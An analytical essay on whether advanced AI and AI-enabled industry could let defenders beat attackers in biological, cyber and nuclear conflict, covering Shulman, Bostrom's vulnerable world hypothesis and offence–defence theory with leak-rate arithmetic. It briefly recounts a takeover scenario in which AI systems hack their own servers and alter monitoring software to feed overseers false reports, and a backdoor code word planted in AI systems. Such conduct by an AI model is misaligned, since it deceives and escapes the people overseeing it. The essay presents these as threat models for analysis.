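# Whether defence can dominate after advanced AI: biological weapons, cyberattacks and nuclear deterrence

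## Three claims about defence after advanced AI

Defence dominance after advanced AI is the conjecture that very capable AI systems would eventually give those who protect civilisation an advantage over those who attack it, whether with biological weapons, cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. AI could also help the attacker in each field, by designing a pathogen, finding a flaw in a power grid's software or locating a hidden missile. Proponents accept this, but argue that good protection is often expensive rather than impossible, and that an economy with abundant machine labour could pay for protection that nobody can afford today.

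The conjecture divides into three claims. All three depend on the arrival of AI-enabled industry, an economy in which AI systems and robots do most of the research, engineering and manufacturing.

1. The biological claim: if AI-enabled industry arrives, defenders can block biological attacks, including attacks with engineered pathogens.
2. The computer claim: if AI-enabled industry arrives, defenders can make computer systems secure enough that hacking does not produce a vulnerable world, that is, a world whose technology makes the devastation of civilisation very likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.
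3. The nuclear claim: if AI-enabled industry arrives, a state can build interceptors in such numbers that they erode mutually assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each devastate the other even after suffering a first strike.

No economy of that kind exists in 2026. Someone could accept all three conditionals and still doubt that AI-enabled industry will ever come, or expect it to come but doubt the claimed consequences. Each claim is also about what defenders could do, not whether or when they would do it. The standard for successful defence differs between the claims too. The computer claim could hold despite a good deal of fraud, espionage and sabotage, so long as none of it endangered civilisation. The nuclear claim is about eroding a deterrent, which a shield could do well before it made anyone safe.

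### Who argues for them

The main source for the industrial premise is Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has written for many years about AI and catastrophic risk. He set it out in 2024 in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the first half of a six-hour podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argues that robots are now limited by a lack of smart and efficient controllers, which advanced AI would supply. Today an extra factory is worth less if there are no extra workers to staff it. Once machines do the work, factories can build more factories and robots more robots, and industry can double repeatedly (within months, on his estimate) until it meets some physical limit, such as the heat that the Earth can shed. He thought it more likely than not that such a transition would clearly begin within twenty years.

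That premise does not in itself favour defenders. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the same industry could produce trillions of small autonomous drones, and he found it "not that implausible" that swarms of them would kill more people per dollar than nuclear weapons. The case for defence therefore needs a separate argument in each field about what the extra labour and material would achieve.

Shulman supports the biological claim, though he only touches on it in these interviews. While discussing reasons to slow down very fast growth, he raised the hypothetical possibility that new technology might make bioweapons very effective for a time, "before expansions of defences make those weapons moot". This example gives reason for worry as well as hope, since the weapons come before the defences. In the second half of the interview, he told 80,000 Hours that trustworthy AI advisers would have helped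 governments to contain COVID-19, and would go on to recommend changes that left society "robust even to an engineered pandemic". He does not describe those changes there, but *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, an essay he wrote in 2020, covers the engineering.

A year before the 80,000 Hours interviews, Shulman focused on the attacker's side in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that bioweapons depend less on large physical equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. A nuclear programme needs uranium mines and centrifuges, while making an infectious organism mainly takes scientific skill. The Soviet Union employed something like 50,000 people on biological weapons and, in his view, achieved little because the biology of the day was poor. Advanced AI would remove that obstacle. So Shulman thinks defence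 wins in the end, but he is rather grim about the period before it does.

He offers little support for the computer claim, because his remarks on software are mostly about its weakness. He told Patel that "our cybersecurity is worse than our physical security by a lot", and he told 80,000 Hours that Russian or Chinese agencies could not go through a product like Windows and find every zero-day in it (a zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it). Both remarks describe present abilities, so neither refutes a claim about what AI-enabled industry could do. The argument for the claim comes from computer science. A program is a finite text, its flaws are mistakes in that text, and a mathematical proof that a machine can check may rule out whole classes of them. Computer scientists call this formal verification. It is slow and expensive when people do it, but AI might make it cheap.

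Shulman does help explain why the computer claim matters so much to the other two. In the takeover scenario he described to Patel, AI systems first break into the servers they run on and alter the software that monitors them. People keep receiving reports that all is well and keep building robots, until an automated army disobeys an order. He also told 80,000 Hours that a contractor could plant a hidden code word in the AI systems it supplies and use it to turn a country's own forces against that country. Automated interceptors and automated vaccine factories are open to the same attack. If the computer claim is false, the other two claims are much weaker, because the defences they describe would run on software that an enemy could seize.

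Shulman told 80,000 Hours that, with enough growth in physical equipment, a state could field "thousands, tens of thousands of interceptors" for each opposing nuclear missile. He added that tiny drones could slip behind a rival's lines to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. He had also told Patel that AI could interpret sensor data well enough to find submarines at sea and missiles on trucks, so that an attacker could destroy them first. Interceptors are a defence in the ordinary sense, while sabotage and the hunt for submarines are counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. The nuclear claim covers only interception, but Shulman's forecast that deterrence would break down relies on all of these methods together. The forecast also assumes a rival "maybe one or two years behind" in technology, so it does not show that defence would beat offence between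 equally advanced states.

He also has no general doctrine that defence wins. When Patel asked him about war between the stars, he gave reasons on both sides. Distance and the speed of light make it hard to send much material against a defender who has a whole star's resources, but the prize might last a billion years, which could justify even a very wasteful attack. He declined to say which consideration was stronger.

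### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The term "vulnerable world" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", published in *Global Policy*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity is good at drawing balls but cannot put them back, because it cannot uninvent a technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

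The formal hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the definition of that condition, which has three parts. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every individual or small group from doing something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when states believe their vital security is at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing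 so badly harmed them.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people can cause a catastrophe. His example is "easy nukes", an alternative history in which physicists find a simple way to make nuclear weapons. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate the world and have an incentive to do it, for instance because striking first looks safe. In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many actors each add slightly to the harm for ordinary reasons, as in a worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and its inventors cause a disaster by accident.

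Bostrom considers several remedies and finds most of them insufficient. The two that remain would each end one part of the semi-anarchic condition. One is preventive policing so effective that a state could stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even where they have strong reasons to defect. To illustrate the policing, he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them. He treats this as an extreme measure, for a case in which the hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is close.

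Cheap and reliable defence would be another way to prevent devastation. Policing stops attackers before they act and governance changes states' incentives, while defence makes attacks fail without changing people or states. If filters and early detection could stop any engineered epidemic, devastation would be unlikely even if the apocalyptic residual went unwatched and knowledge of how to make pathogens spread. The defence must be cheap enough to cover poor countries as well as rich ones, and it must be reliable because an attacker who fails may try again. It suits Type-1 vulnerabilities best, since interceptors do nothing about accumulated emissions and a defence helps against an unforeseen accident only if it is already in place.

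Bostrom himself argues that people should slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, because the order in which inventions arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. He calls this principle differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, makes a similar plea for defensive technology in his "d/acc" manifesto. Nielsen points out that markets as they stand supply too little safety because it is largely a public good, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has explained how to make it profitable.

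Nielsen asks more broadly whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap, almost ungovernable instructions for immense destruction. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the semi-anarchic condition persists, and regards the two as positions on a continuum. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen assumed a friendly world for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario also led him to work out how much energy a nuclear weapon needs. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs about 5 cents wholesale, is almost 4 million joules. The same energy would therefore cost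 roughly $50,000 as electricity. Actual bombs are cheaper still, and he puts the American B83 at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. He concludes that nuclear weapons stay out of private hands because plutonium oxide is difficult to make and its distribution is controlled, not because the energy is expensive.

The fact that ruin has not already happened by chance gives little reason to think it would be hard to cause deliberately. Nielsen argues that chance explores only a minute part of what is physically possible, while someone who understands the science can search in the right place.

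Nielsen observes that recipes for ruin do not depend on the laws of physics alone. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, and fire is far less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. On this view, whether a technology is a black ball depends on everything else a civilisation has, so a change in defences can make it one or stop it from being one. This is the strongest support that Nielsen's notes offer for the three claims, but it does not establish any of them, because it shows only that protection can matter, not that it can keep up with new threats.

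He is still uneasy about the remedy. He calls missile shields, real-time vaccines and cities hardened like maximum-containment laboratories "technological solutionism", the habit of answering technology with more technology. He objects that every such answer transfers power to the people who build it, and wonders whether a surveillance system with strong guarantees of liberty might be possible instead. He also doubts that "provably safe" AI, as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2023, would be enough, because it seems to him to work only if good actors build the most capable systems. A similar doubt applies to the claim about computers, since a proof protects only those who run the software it covers.

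### Mutually assured destruction and second-strike capability

Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers can devastate the other even after being struck first. Neither can gain by attacking, since its own cities would be destroyed within hours. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this position during the Cold War. MAD can work without goodwill or trust, as long as each government can be found and values what it would lose. Shulman told Patel that the threat might deter a hostile AI much less, because the AI might not mind losing individual copies of itself as long as some survived with the means to rebuild.

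The destruction is "assured" because of second-strike capability, the nuclear forces that a state can still use after absorbing a first strike. States protect these forces by hiding submarines at sea, moving missiles on trucks and burying others in hardened silos. The surviving warheads must also reach their targets. If a state has N warheads, a share s survives the first strike and a share l of the survivors gets through the enemy's defences, the number that arrives is N × s × l. If N is 1,000, one in ten survives and one in ten of those gets through, ten warheads arrive, which is still enough to destroy ten cities. Without a first strike, the defender would have to stop 99 per cent of the warheads, rather than 90, to get the same result. Interception is therefore much more effective for a state that strikes first, which is why Shulman's drones and submarine hunters matter to a claim about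 interceptors.

The nuclear claim differs in kind from the other two because one state's successful defence makes its rival less safe. When a country filters its air or repairs its software, its neighbours lose only a way to harm it, and they may even gain, since an epidemic that stops in one country does not cross the border. By contrast, a working missile shield takes away the other side's deterrent, which protects that side from attack. It could also create the temptation to strike first that Bostrom classes as a Type-2a vulnerability. Shulman presents the end of deterrence as a danger. He told 80,000 Hours that each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy having its rival at its mercy, which leaves room for agreements if governments prepare them early. One precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed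 to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

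## What the offence–defence balance measures and what dominance requires

The offence–defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to achieve a stated aim with what the defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $3 billion to seize a province and the defender needs $1 billion to hold it, the balance is 3:1. A ratio above one favours the defence.

Political scientists developed the idea of an offence–defence balance to explain war and peace between states. Robert Jervis gave it its best-known form in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mild when defence has the advantage, because a threatened neighbour can restore its safety by spending less than the first state spent, so an arms race soon dies out. He also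 separated spending from timing. Even where defence is cheap to build, two states may have forces so exposed that whoever strikes first wins, which makes a crisis between them dangerous in a way that a cost ratio does not measure.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They argued that critics had exaggerated how hard it is to measure. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, places Jervis among those who think the technology of the day sets one balance for the whole world. Other scholars think each pair of states has its own balance, which also depends on geography, nationalism and how far a conqueror can use what it captures to conquer more. The second view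 suits the claims about AI better, because the same interceptors might stop every missile from a small arsenal but very few from a large one. The claim that defence wins therefore means little unless we know who the attacker is.

The prices of individual weapons are a poor guide to the offence–defence balance. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that anti-tank missiles costing about $20,000 had restored the defence's advantage over tanks costing half a million. That 25:1 price ratio leaves out the missiles that miss, the soldiers who fire them and whatever the attacker sends to kill those soldiers first. Jervis reported that closer study of the war had cast doubt on the early optimism, and he declined to give a verdict.

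Experts have also misjudged the balance badly. Before 1914, European governments expected the next war to be short and decisive, as Bismarck's wars had been, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Britain and France then expected defence to go on dominating, but in 1940 the German army broke through. These misjudgements concerned weapons that already existed, and there is much less evidence for forecasting the weapons and shields of an AI-enabled industry.

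### How the ratio depends on the attacker's aim

"You don't understand the offense-defense balance", a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, argues that people who hope to make the world safer with defensive technology often mistakenly treat the balance as a single number. In its invented example, the balance is 3:1 if Countryland wants to seize half of Nationplace, which is mountainous. The balance falls to 1:1 if Countryland wants all of Nationplace, because Nationplace has too few people to guard its whole territory.

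The essay gives only ratios, but suppose that taking half of Nationplace costs Countryland $30 billion, and that Nationplace can prevent it by fortifying a few passes for $10 billion. Taking all of Nationplace costs Countryland $45 billion, and preventing that also costs $45 billion, because Nationplace must now fortify every valley. The larger aim raises the defender's costs faster than the attacker's, even though neither country's technology has changed. According to the essay, a modest improvement in the defence of the passes might even lead Countryland to choose the larger aim.

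Nuclear weapons are a real example of the same effect. If the aim is to destroy an enemy's cities, offence has an enormous advantage. Jervis wrote in 1978 that experts generally agreed defence was impossible. If the aim is to disarm the enemy so that it cannot strike back, defence has the advantage, because a state can protect its second-strike capability for much less than its rival must spend to threaten it. Jervis concluded that nuclear deterrence had much the same result as a strong defence. Security was cheap (the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack), both sides could have it at once, and neither gained by striking first. The nuclear claim is about changing the balance over cities, which could upset the stability that Jervis described.

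### Criticisms of the concept

Scholars of war have attacked the offence–defence balance for decades. Lynn-Jones, who edited the journal *International Security*, lists the standard objections:

- Nobody can sort weapons reliably into offensive and defensive ones.
- Governments often misjudge the balance.
- Other factors may matter more.
- Defence always has the advantage, so the balance explains little.
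- States manipulate the balance to suit their strategies.

Lynn-Jones answered all of these objections in 1995 and found many of them unpersuasive. He agrees, for instance, that it is often difficult to sort weapons into offensive and defensive, but denies that the theory needs to do so. A cost ratio can include a tank on either side, as long as the analyst specifies the attacker's goal.

Several of these objections are weaker when the question is whether protection is possible rather than why wars happen. An air filter removes a virus whether or not the government understands the balance. The objection about manipulation still applies, because attackers study defences and choose the attacks those defences handle worst. A ratio calculated for today's attacks may not hold for attacks designed in response.

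Later critics argued that some definitions of the balance are too broad. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera treated it as the feasibility of conquest and counted diplomacy and domestic politics among its causes. His critics replied that this makes the theory's main prediction, that war is likelier when conquest is easy, nearly true by definition. Three of them set out their objections to Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann in an exchange of letters, *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (1998). A claim about defence after advanced AI can have the same flaw. If "defence dominates" only means that defenders will win, it predicts nothing, so a useful version must state costs and aims beforehand.

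The theory also has a weak empirical record. Lynn-Jones reports that several scholars tested whether the balance could explain who won battles and how often wars broke out, and concluded that it could not. At a conference at Harvard in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the theory should be abandoned. Lynn-Jones preferred to stop looking for a single balance and accept a family of theories with different measures. Two decades later, Blagden (2021) was still asking in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* whether a meaningful balance exists. The failed tests count more against the claim that cheap defence leads to peace than against the claim that defence can be cheap, so someone could accept all three claims about AI and still have little reason to expect fewer wars.

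Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, objects that the usual measures leave out how armies fight. He criticised the existing theory in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) and developed an alternative in his book *Military Power*. According to a 2005 review of the book, he holds that "force employment", the doctrine an army follows in using its troops and weapons, affects the outcome of battles as much as the size of the armies and the quality of their technology. Two armies with identical equipment may therefore face very different balances. If Biddle is right, analysts cannot determine the balance from technology alone. Advanced AI might reduce the differences in skill that he stresses by giving every army a competent planner, or increase them if one side's systems plan much better. Biddle's evidence comes from human armies, so it does not show which effect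 to expect.

Rebecca Slayton made a related argument about computer networks in 2017. As Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) summarise it in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the balance depends on what it costs to build and run a capable organisation, and these costs fall unevenly. A bank with a large security team and a small hospital with old machines may run the same operating system and face the same criminals, yet have very different balances. Slayton considers it too simple to say, as many do, that offence dominates because an attacker needs only one way in while the defender must guard them all. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, give a version of that common view for AI: exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than building a complete defence. Woodward and Rogoyski apply Slayton's argument to AI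 and expect that well-resourced defenders may gain while poorer organisations and states fall further behind, a difference that an average over all defenders would hide.

### Two balances in one rivalry

There is one offence–defence balance when the attacker is known, as when a terrorist threatens a city, but there are two when two states threaten each other, because either might attack. The Course Correct credits Glaser and Kaufmann with the "compound" balance, which combines the two by multiplying their ratios.

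In the essay's example, Countryland must spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace spends to defend itself, so the ratio of attack to defence spending is 3:1. But Countryland is so exposed that Nationplace can attack it for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2. According to the essay, the rivalry as a whole therefore favours offence, and both countries have an incentive to attack.

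Whether the multiplication is justified depends on what the product means. Write A for the cost of attacking and D for the cost of defending, with a subscript for each country. The compound balance is

(A<sub>C</sub> / D<sub>N</sub>) × (A<sub>N</sub> / D<sub>C</sub>) = (A<sub>C</sub> / D<sub>C</sub>) × (A<sub>N</sub> / D<sub>N</sub>).

The right-hand side divides each country's cost of attacking by its cost of defending, then multiplies the two ratios. If the product is below one, attack is cheaper than defence for at least one country, but the product alone does not determine which one, or whether this is true of both.

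Two hypothetical sets of prices both fit the essay's ratios and give a compound balance of 1:2. In the first, Nationplace would pay $10 billion either to attack or to defend, while Countryland would pay $30 billion to attack and $60 billion to defend. Attack is therefore cheaper than defence for Countryland. In the second, Nationplace would pay $1 billion to attack and $10 billion to defend, while Countryland would pay $30 billion to attack and $6 billion to defend. Attack is now cheaper only for Nationplace, and defence would cost Countryland a fifth as much as attack.

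The essay bases its stronger conclusion on comparative advantage. Nationplace has a sixfold advantage over Countryland in attack but only a threefold advantage in defence, so the essay predicts that Nationplace will prefer attack. In trade theory, comparative advantage gives both parties a reason to specialise because they can exchange what they make. Rival states make no such exchange, and a state that spends everything on attack remains undefended unless its attack destroys the enemy's means of hitting back.

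The product also leaves out retaliation. Suppose that each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other's cities for a hundredth of what it would cost to protect them. The compound balance is 1:10,000, heavily in favour of attack. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly in this position under mutually assured destruction, and neither attacked. Multiplying the ratios is a reasonable way to summarise costs, since the units cancel, but it doesn't reliably predict what governments will do.

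The essay then combines several rivalries by taking their geometric mean, though it describes the right method as an open question. With one rivalry at 3:1 and another at 1:50, the mean is about 1:4. Any average can mislead here, because safety in one rivalry does not make up for disaster in another. With nine rivalries at 3:1 and one at 1:50, the geometric mean is about 1.8:1, which appears to favour defence even though the tenth rival could easily destroy the country. The essay also suggests weighting conflicts by the harm they would do, or checking whether any single conflict passes a dangerous threshold. The threshold is better suited to studying catastrophes.

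### From a cost ratio to an adequate defence

Defence can dominate only if the defender can afford it and it works often enough, and the ratio of attack to defence spending measures neither. If a terrorist group spends $1 million on an attack and a country spends $10 billion to make it fail, the ratio is 1:10,000 in favour of offence, but a rich country might pay that every year without much trouble. Conversely, a defence that costs a third of what the attacker spends may still let through one attack in fifty, and one success may be enough for the attacker. The ratio may also change as both sides spend more, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue.

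Lynn-Jones sketched an experiment that shows how much a single offence–defence ratio leaves out. The US Army would give a defending commander a fixed sum to hold a position at its training centre in California, and give an attacking commander larger and larger sums until the attackers won every time, or 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The amount the attackers needed would be the balance. Lynn-Jones says that any threshold will do as long as it stays the same from year to year, which is sensible for tracking a trend. But the threshold matters a great deal for catastrophes, because the defender needs to know what it costs to reduce the attackers' chance of winning to almost nothing, and that cost can't be read from the sum at which attackers win nine times in ten.

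The share of attacks that get through a defence is its leak rate, p. If attackers make N independent attempts, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

With 100 attempts a year and a leak rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the leak rate must be about one attack in 10,000. When the tolerable yearly risk is small, the required leak rate is roughly that risk divided by the number of attempts.

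| Attempts a year | Chance of at least one success at a 1% leak rate | Leak rate that keeps the chance at about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.001% |

Even a yearly risk of 1 per cent is high if one successful attack would end civilisation, because it compounds to 63 per cent over a century. To keep the risk for the whole century to 1 per cent against 100 attempts a year, a defence could let through only about one attack in a million.

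Defenders can achieve a very low leak rate, the share of attacks that get through, by combining several imperfect protections. Two layers that each let through 1 per cent of attacks let through 0.01 per cent together, provided that they fail independently. Confirming that the rate is this low is much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 0.01 per cent, a tester would need about 30,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. Nobody could stage that many epidemics or missile attacks, so claims about very low leak rates have to rest partly on calculation.

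Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose a defence has a 1 per cent chance each year of containing a flaw that lets everything through, and otherwise stops everything. Its average leak rate is still 1 per cent. With 100 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the attempts were independent, but in a year with the flaw all 100 succeed. Failures are therefore rarer but much larger. This pattern is likely in computing, where one zero-day can let an attacker into every machine that runs the same program.

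Attackers also choose their targets. If 99 towns out of 100 have a leak rate of 0.0001 and the last has a leak rate of 10 per cent, an attacker who can find the last town will target it, and at least one of 100 attempts there will almost certainly succeed. The relevant p is then the leak rate at the weakest place that would still give the attacker what they want. Slayton's point about uneven organisations therefore matters for catastrophic risk, because an epidemic can start in the least protected country and spread to the others.

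### Deterrence, attribution and smaller harms

The leak rate can be higher if attackers make fewer attempts or if a successful attack does less damage. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. If fear of punishment cuts attempts from 100 a year to five, a leak rate of 0.2 per cent, rather than 0.01 per cent, is enough to keep the yearly risk at 1 per cent. A good defence may itself deter attackers, because an attack that will probably fail is less attractive. The essay in The Course Correct describes this hope but expresses doubt that defensive technology will produce much deterrence. The threat of punishment also will not deter the few people whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

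Attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack, makes the threat of punishment believable and stops attackers from trying again. An attacker who would make ten attempts if left alone will make only about two on average if the police have an even chance of catching him after each one. This works even against someone who does not care about punishment, as long as a failed attack leaves evidence. Attribution is sometimes possible in computer networks too. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign run largely by its own AI system and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski do not report that anyone was punished for it, and a state can protect its hackers from arrest.

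Defenders can also limit the harm after an attack gets through. If only a share q of successful attacks grows into a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)<sup>N</sup>. Early detection and quarantine might stop nine outbreaks in ten from becoming pandemics, making q 0.1. With five attempts a year, the leak rate could then be as high as one in 50 for the same yearly risk, compared with the earlier requirement of one in 10,000, without any change to the barrier itself. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured N or q for the world after advanced AI.

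### The test in each field

Evidence could support or refute a claim of defence dominance if the claim specified who attacks, what counts as success, how many attempts to expect and how much leakage is tolerable.

For biological weapons, the attackers who matter most are small groups and individuals, though states and hostile AI systems could also attack. There is only one balance to consider, because a society that protects itself against epidemics is not choosing between defence and an attack of its own. Corsi and colleagues' analysis of AI treats society as a whole as the defender, which suits a threat that crosses borders. An attack succeeds if it causes a pandemic that devastates civilisation, so a release that infects a hundred people and then dies out counts as a failure. Serious attempts are rare today, but they could become common if AI removed the need for scientific skill. With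 ten attempts a year, each could have no more than a one in 1,000 chance of success if the yearly risk of a devastating pandemic were to stay within 1 per cent. Deterrence would help little against the most determined attackers, so most of the reduction in risk must come from barriers to attack and from containing outbreaks early.

Criminals, spies, armed forces and perhaps AI systems acting on their own make an enormous number of attempts to break into computer systems, and that number is likely to grow. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a shortage of skilled labour was the main limit on the volume of attacks, and that AI is removing it. The campaign of 2025 aimed at about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. That is a high leak rate, but those intrusions did not endanger civilisation. The computer claim counts an attack as a success only if it causes harm on the scale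 of a lasting power failure across a continent or the seizure of an automated army. If the systems that could cause such harm face a million attempts a year, keeping the yearly risk to 1 per cent requires a leak rate of one in 100 million, which no realistic testing could establish. Repeated attempts against one program are also not independent, because they all depend on whether it contains a usable flaw. If it contains none, every attempt through that program fails, so the computer claim depends on proof that programs contain no such flaws, as well as on better filters and faster repairs.

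The nuclear case involves states, each of which may be attacker or defender, so both balances matter. The attempts are warheads that arrive together in a single war, and deterrence has so far prevented any such war. What counts as success depends on whose aim we consider. In the earlier example, 100 warheads survived a first strike and a tenth of them got through. If only 1 per cent got through, the expected loss would fall from ten cities to one, but there would still be a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one. To have a 99 per cent chance of losing none, the interceptors could let through only one warhead in 10,000. The nuclear claim requires much less than that. A defence that let through 1 per cent would turn the destruction of a country into the probable loss of a city or two. A government that would not accept the loss of even one city would still be deterred, but its rival could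 not be sure that the government felt that way.

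## Whether a much larger economy favours the defender

All three claims about defence assume that AI-enabled industry would supply far more labour and material than anyone has today. Attackers might also grow richer, so whether this growth would favour defenders depends on how large the economy could become, who would own it, and whether extra spending by both sides would help defence more than attack.

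### How large the economy could become

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman bases his estimate on sunlight. Humanity now uses roughly 10<sup>13</sup> watts, while the sun delivers about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts to the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 per cent of that would give each of 8 billion people a little over a million watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If computers and robots became as efficient as biology, a million watts could run either 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots for every person.

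The AI labour would also be cheap to produce, because developers train a system once and can then copy it onto every new chip. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, which would cost $876,000 at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of skilled Americans earn. At that rate, 50,000 copies would do about $44 billion of work a year (Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion). Shulman expects the price of such labour to collapse as supply grows, so this figure, which uses today's wages, indicates how much skilled work there would be but not how rich people would feel.

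Shulman bases his estimate of the speed of growth on how quickly machines could earn the money, or generate the energy, needed to replace them. He put the price of a leading AI chip at about $30,000 and estimated that its raw computing speed was close to a brain's. Software that used the chip as well as a skilled person uses a brain would earn that sum in 300 hours, less than two weeks of continuous work. He concedes that the price would rise if manufacturers tried to expand very fast. The chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 but owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment, which it normally pays off over several years. He also cites studies finding that solar panels in the best locations generate the energy used to make them in about eight months. He expects roughly a tenfold improvement, which would allow solar power to double in about a month.

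Physics permits such speeds, since cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, but this does not show that engineers could match them with steel and silicon. However, the argument for defence does not depend on industry doubling every month. An industry that doubled every two years would be about a thousand times larger after twenty years.

### The dispute over growth

Shulman reports that most economists think explosive growth, often defined as 30 per cent a year or more, is extremely unlikely. Their main reason is the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, those that do not improve take up a growing share of the economy and slow its overall growth. Slow parts can limit a single project in the same way. If machines did nine-tenths of the work a thousand times faster and the last tenth took as long as before, the project would still take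 about a tenth of its original time.

Shulman replies that economists often assume, without noticing, that AI will be unable to do some human jobs, such as management or plumbing. If AI and robots can do every job, it is hard to name an industry that would hold the others back. He adds that people became vastly richer even as farming shrank from most of the economy to a small part of it. His argument holds only if machines can do every job, which many economists doubt. He allows one exception, for processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as growing a crystal or raising a child. A vaccine trial that must wait to see who falls ill has the same problem.

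A chip factory now takes years to build, which Shulman attributes partly to chipmakers expanding cautiously for fear of a fall in demand and partly to the difficulty of training engineers quickly. He argues that AI could supply the engineering skill, and people could do the physical work under its direction until there were enough robots. Governments might still forbid the building, as many have done with housing and nuclear power. He expects some country, perhaps the United Arab Emirates, to allow it because the gains would be enormous, and others to follow for fear of military weakness. He thinks only an agreement among the great powers could hold growth back for long, though he hopes they would at least slow it.

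Permissive countries make it more likely that AI-enabled industry would exist somewhere, but they do not ensure that every defender would have it. One state could use it to build interceptors, while an epidemic might still start in a country that had banned the factories or could not afford them.

A much larger economy was still a forecast in late 2026, when no factory could build a copy of itself without human workers. There is better evidence that AI speeds up digital work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that general-purpose AI was helping to make cyberattacks faster and larger, mostly by accelerating existing methods, though nobody knew how much it had changed the number of attacks. Speeding up cyberattacks is far short of automating research as a whole, and it is very weak evidence about mines or factories. Shulman's account suggests a better test. In the past,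 he says, doubling the world's computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. If AI is replacing human labour across the economy, that increase should rise towards a full doubling.

### The argument from unequal resources

Suppose that a defence costs k times as much as the attack it has to stop. If the attacker spends A and the defender can spend D, the defence holds as long as

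D > k × A, or D/A > k.

Here k is the inverse of the offence–defence balance, so a balance of 1:10 means that k is 10. A country that spends $100 billion on protection against a group with $1 million outspends it 100,000 to one, and could defend itself even if k were 50,000, meaning that defence was 50,000 times as expensive as attack. Against a rival state that spends $50 billion, the same country can defend itself only if k is below two.

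If the economy grows a hundredfold and everyone shares proportionally in the growth, the ratios of the defender's resources to those of small groups and peer states stay the same. The argument that a larger economy favours the defender is strong against small groups, because they already have far fewer resources, but weak against peer states, because shared growth gives the defender no resource advantage over them.

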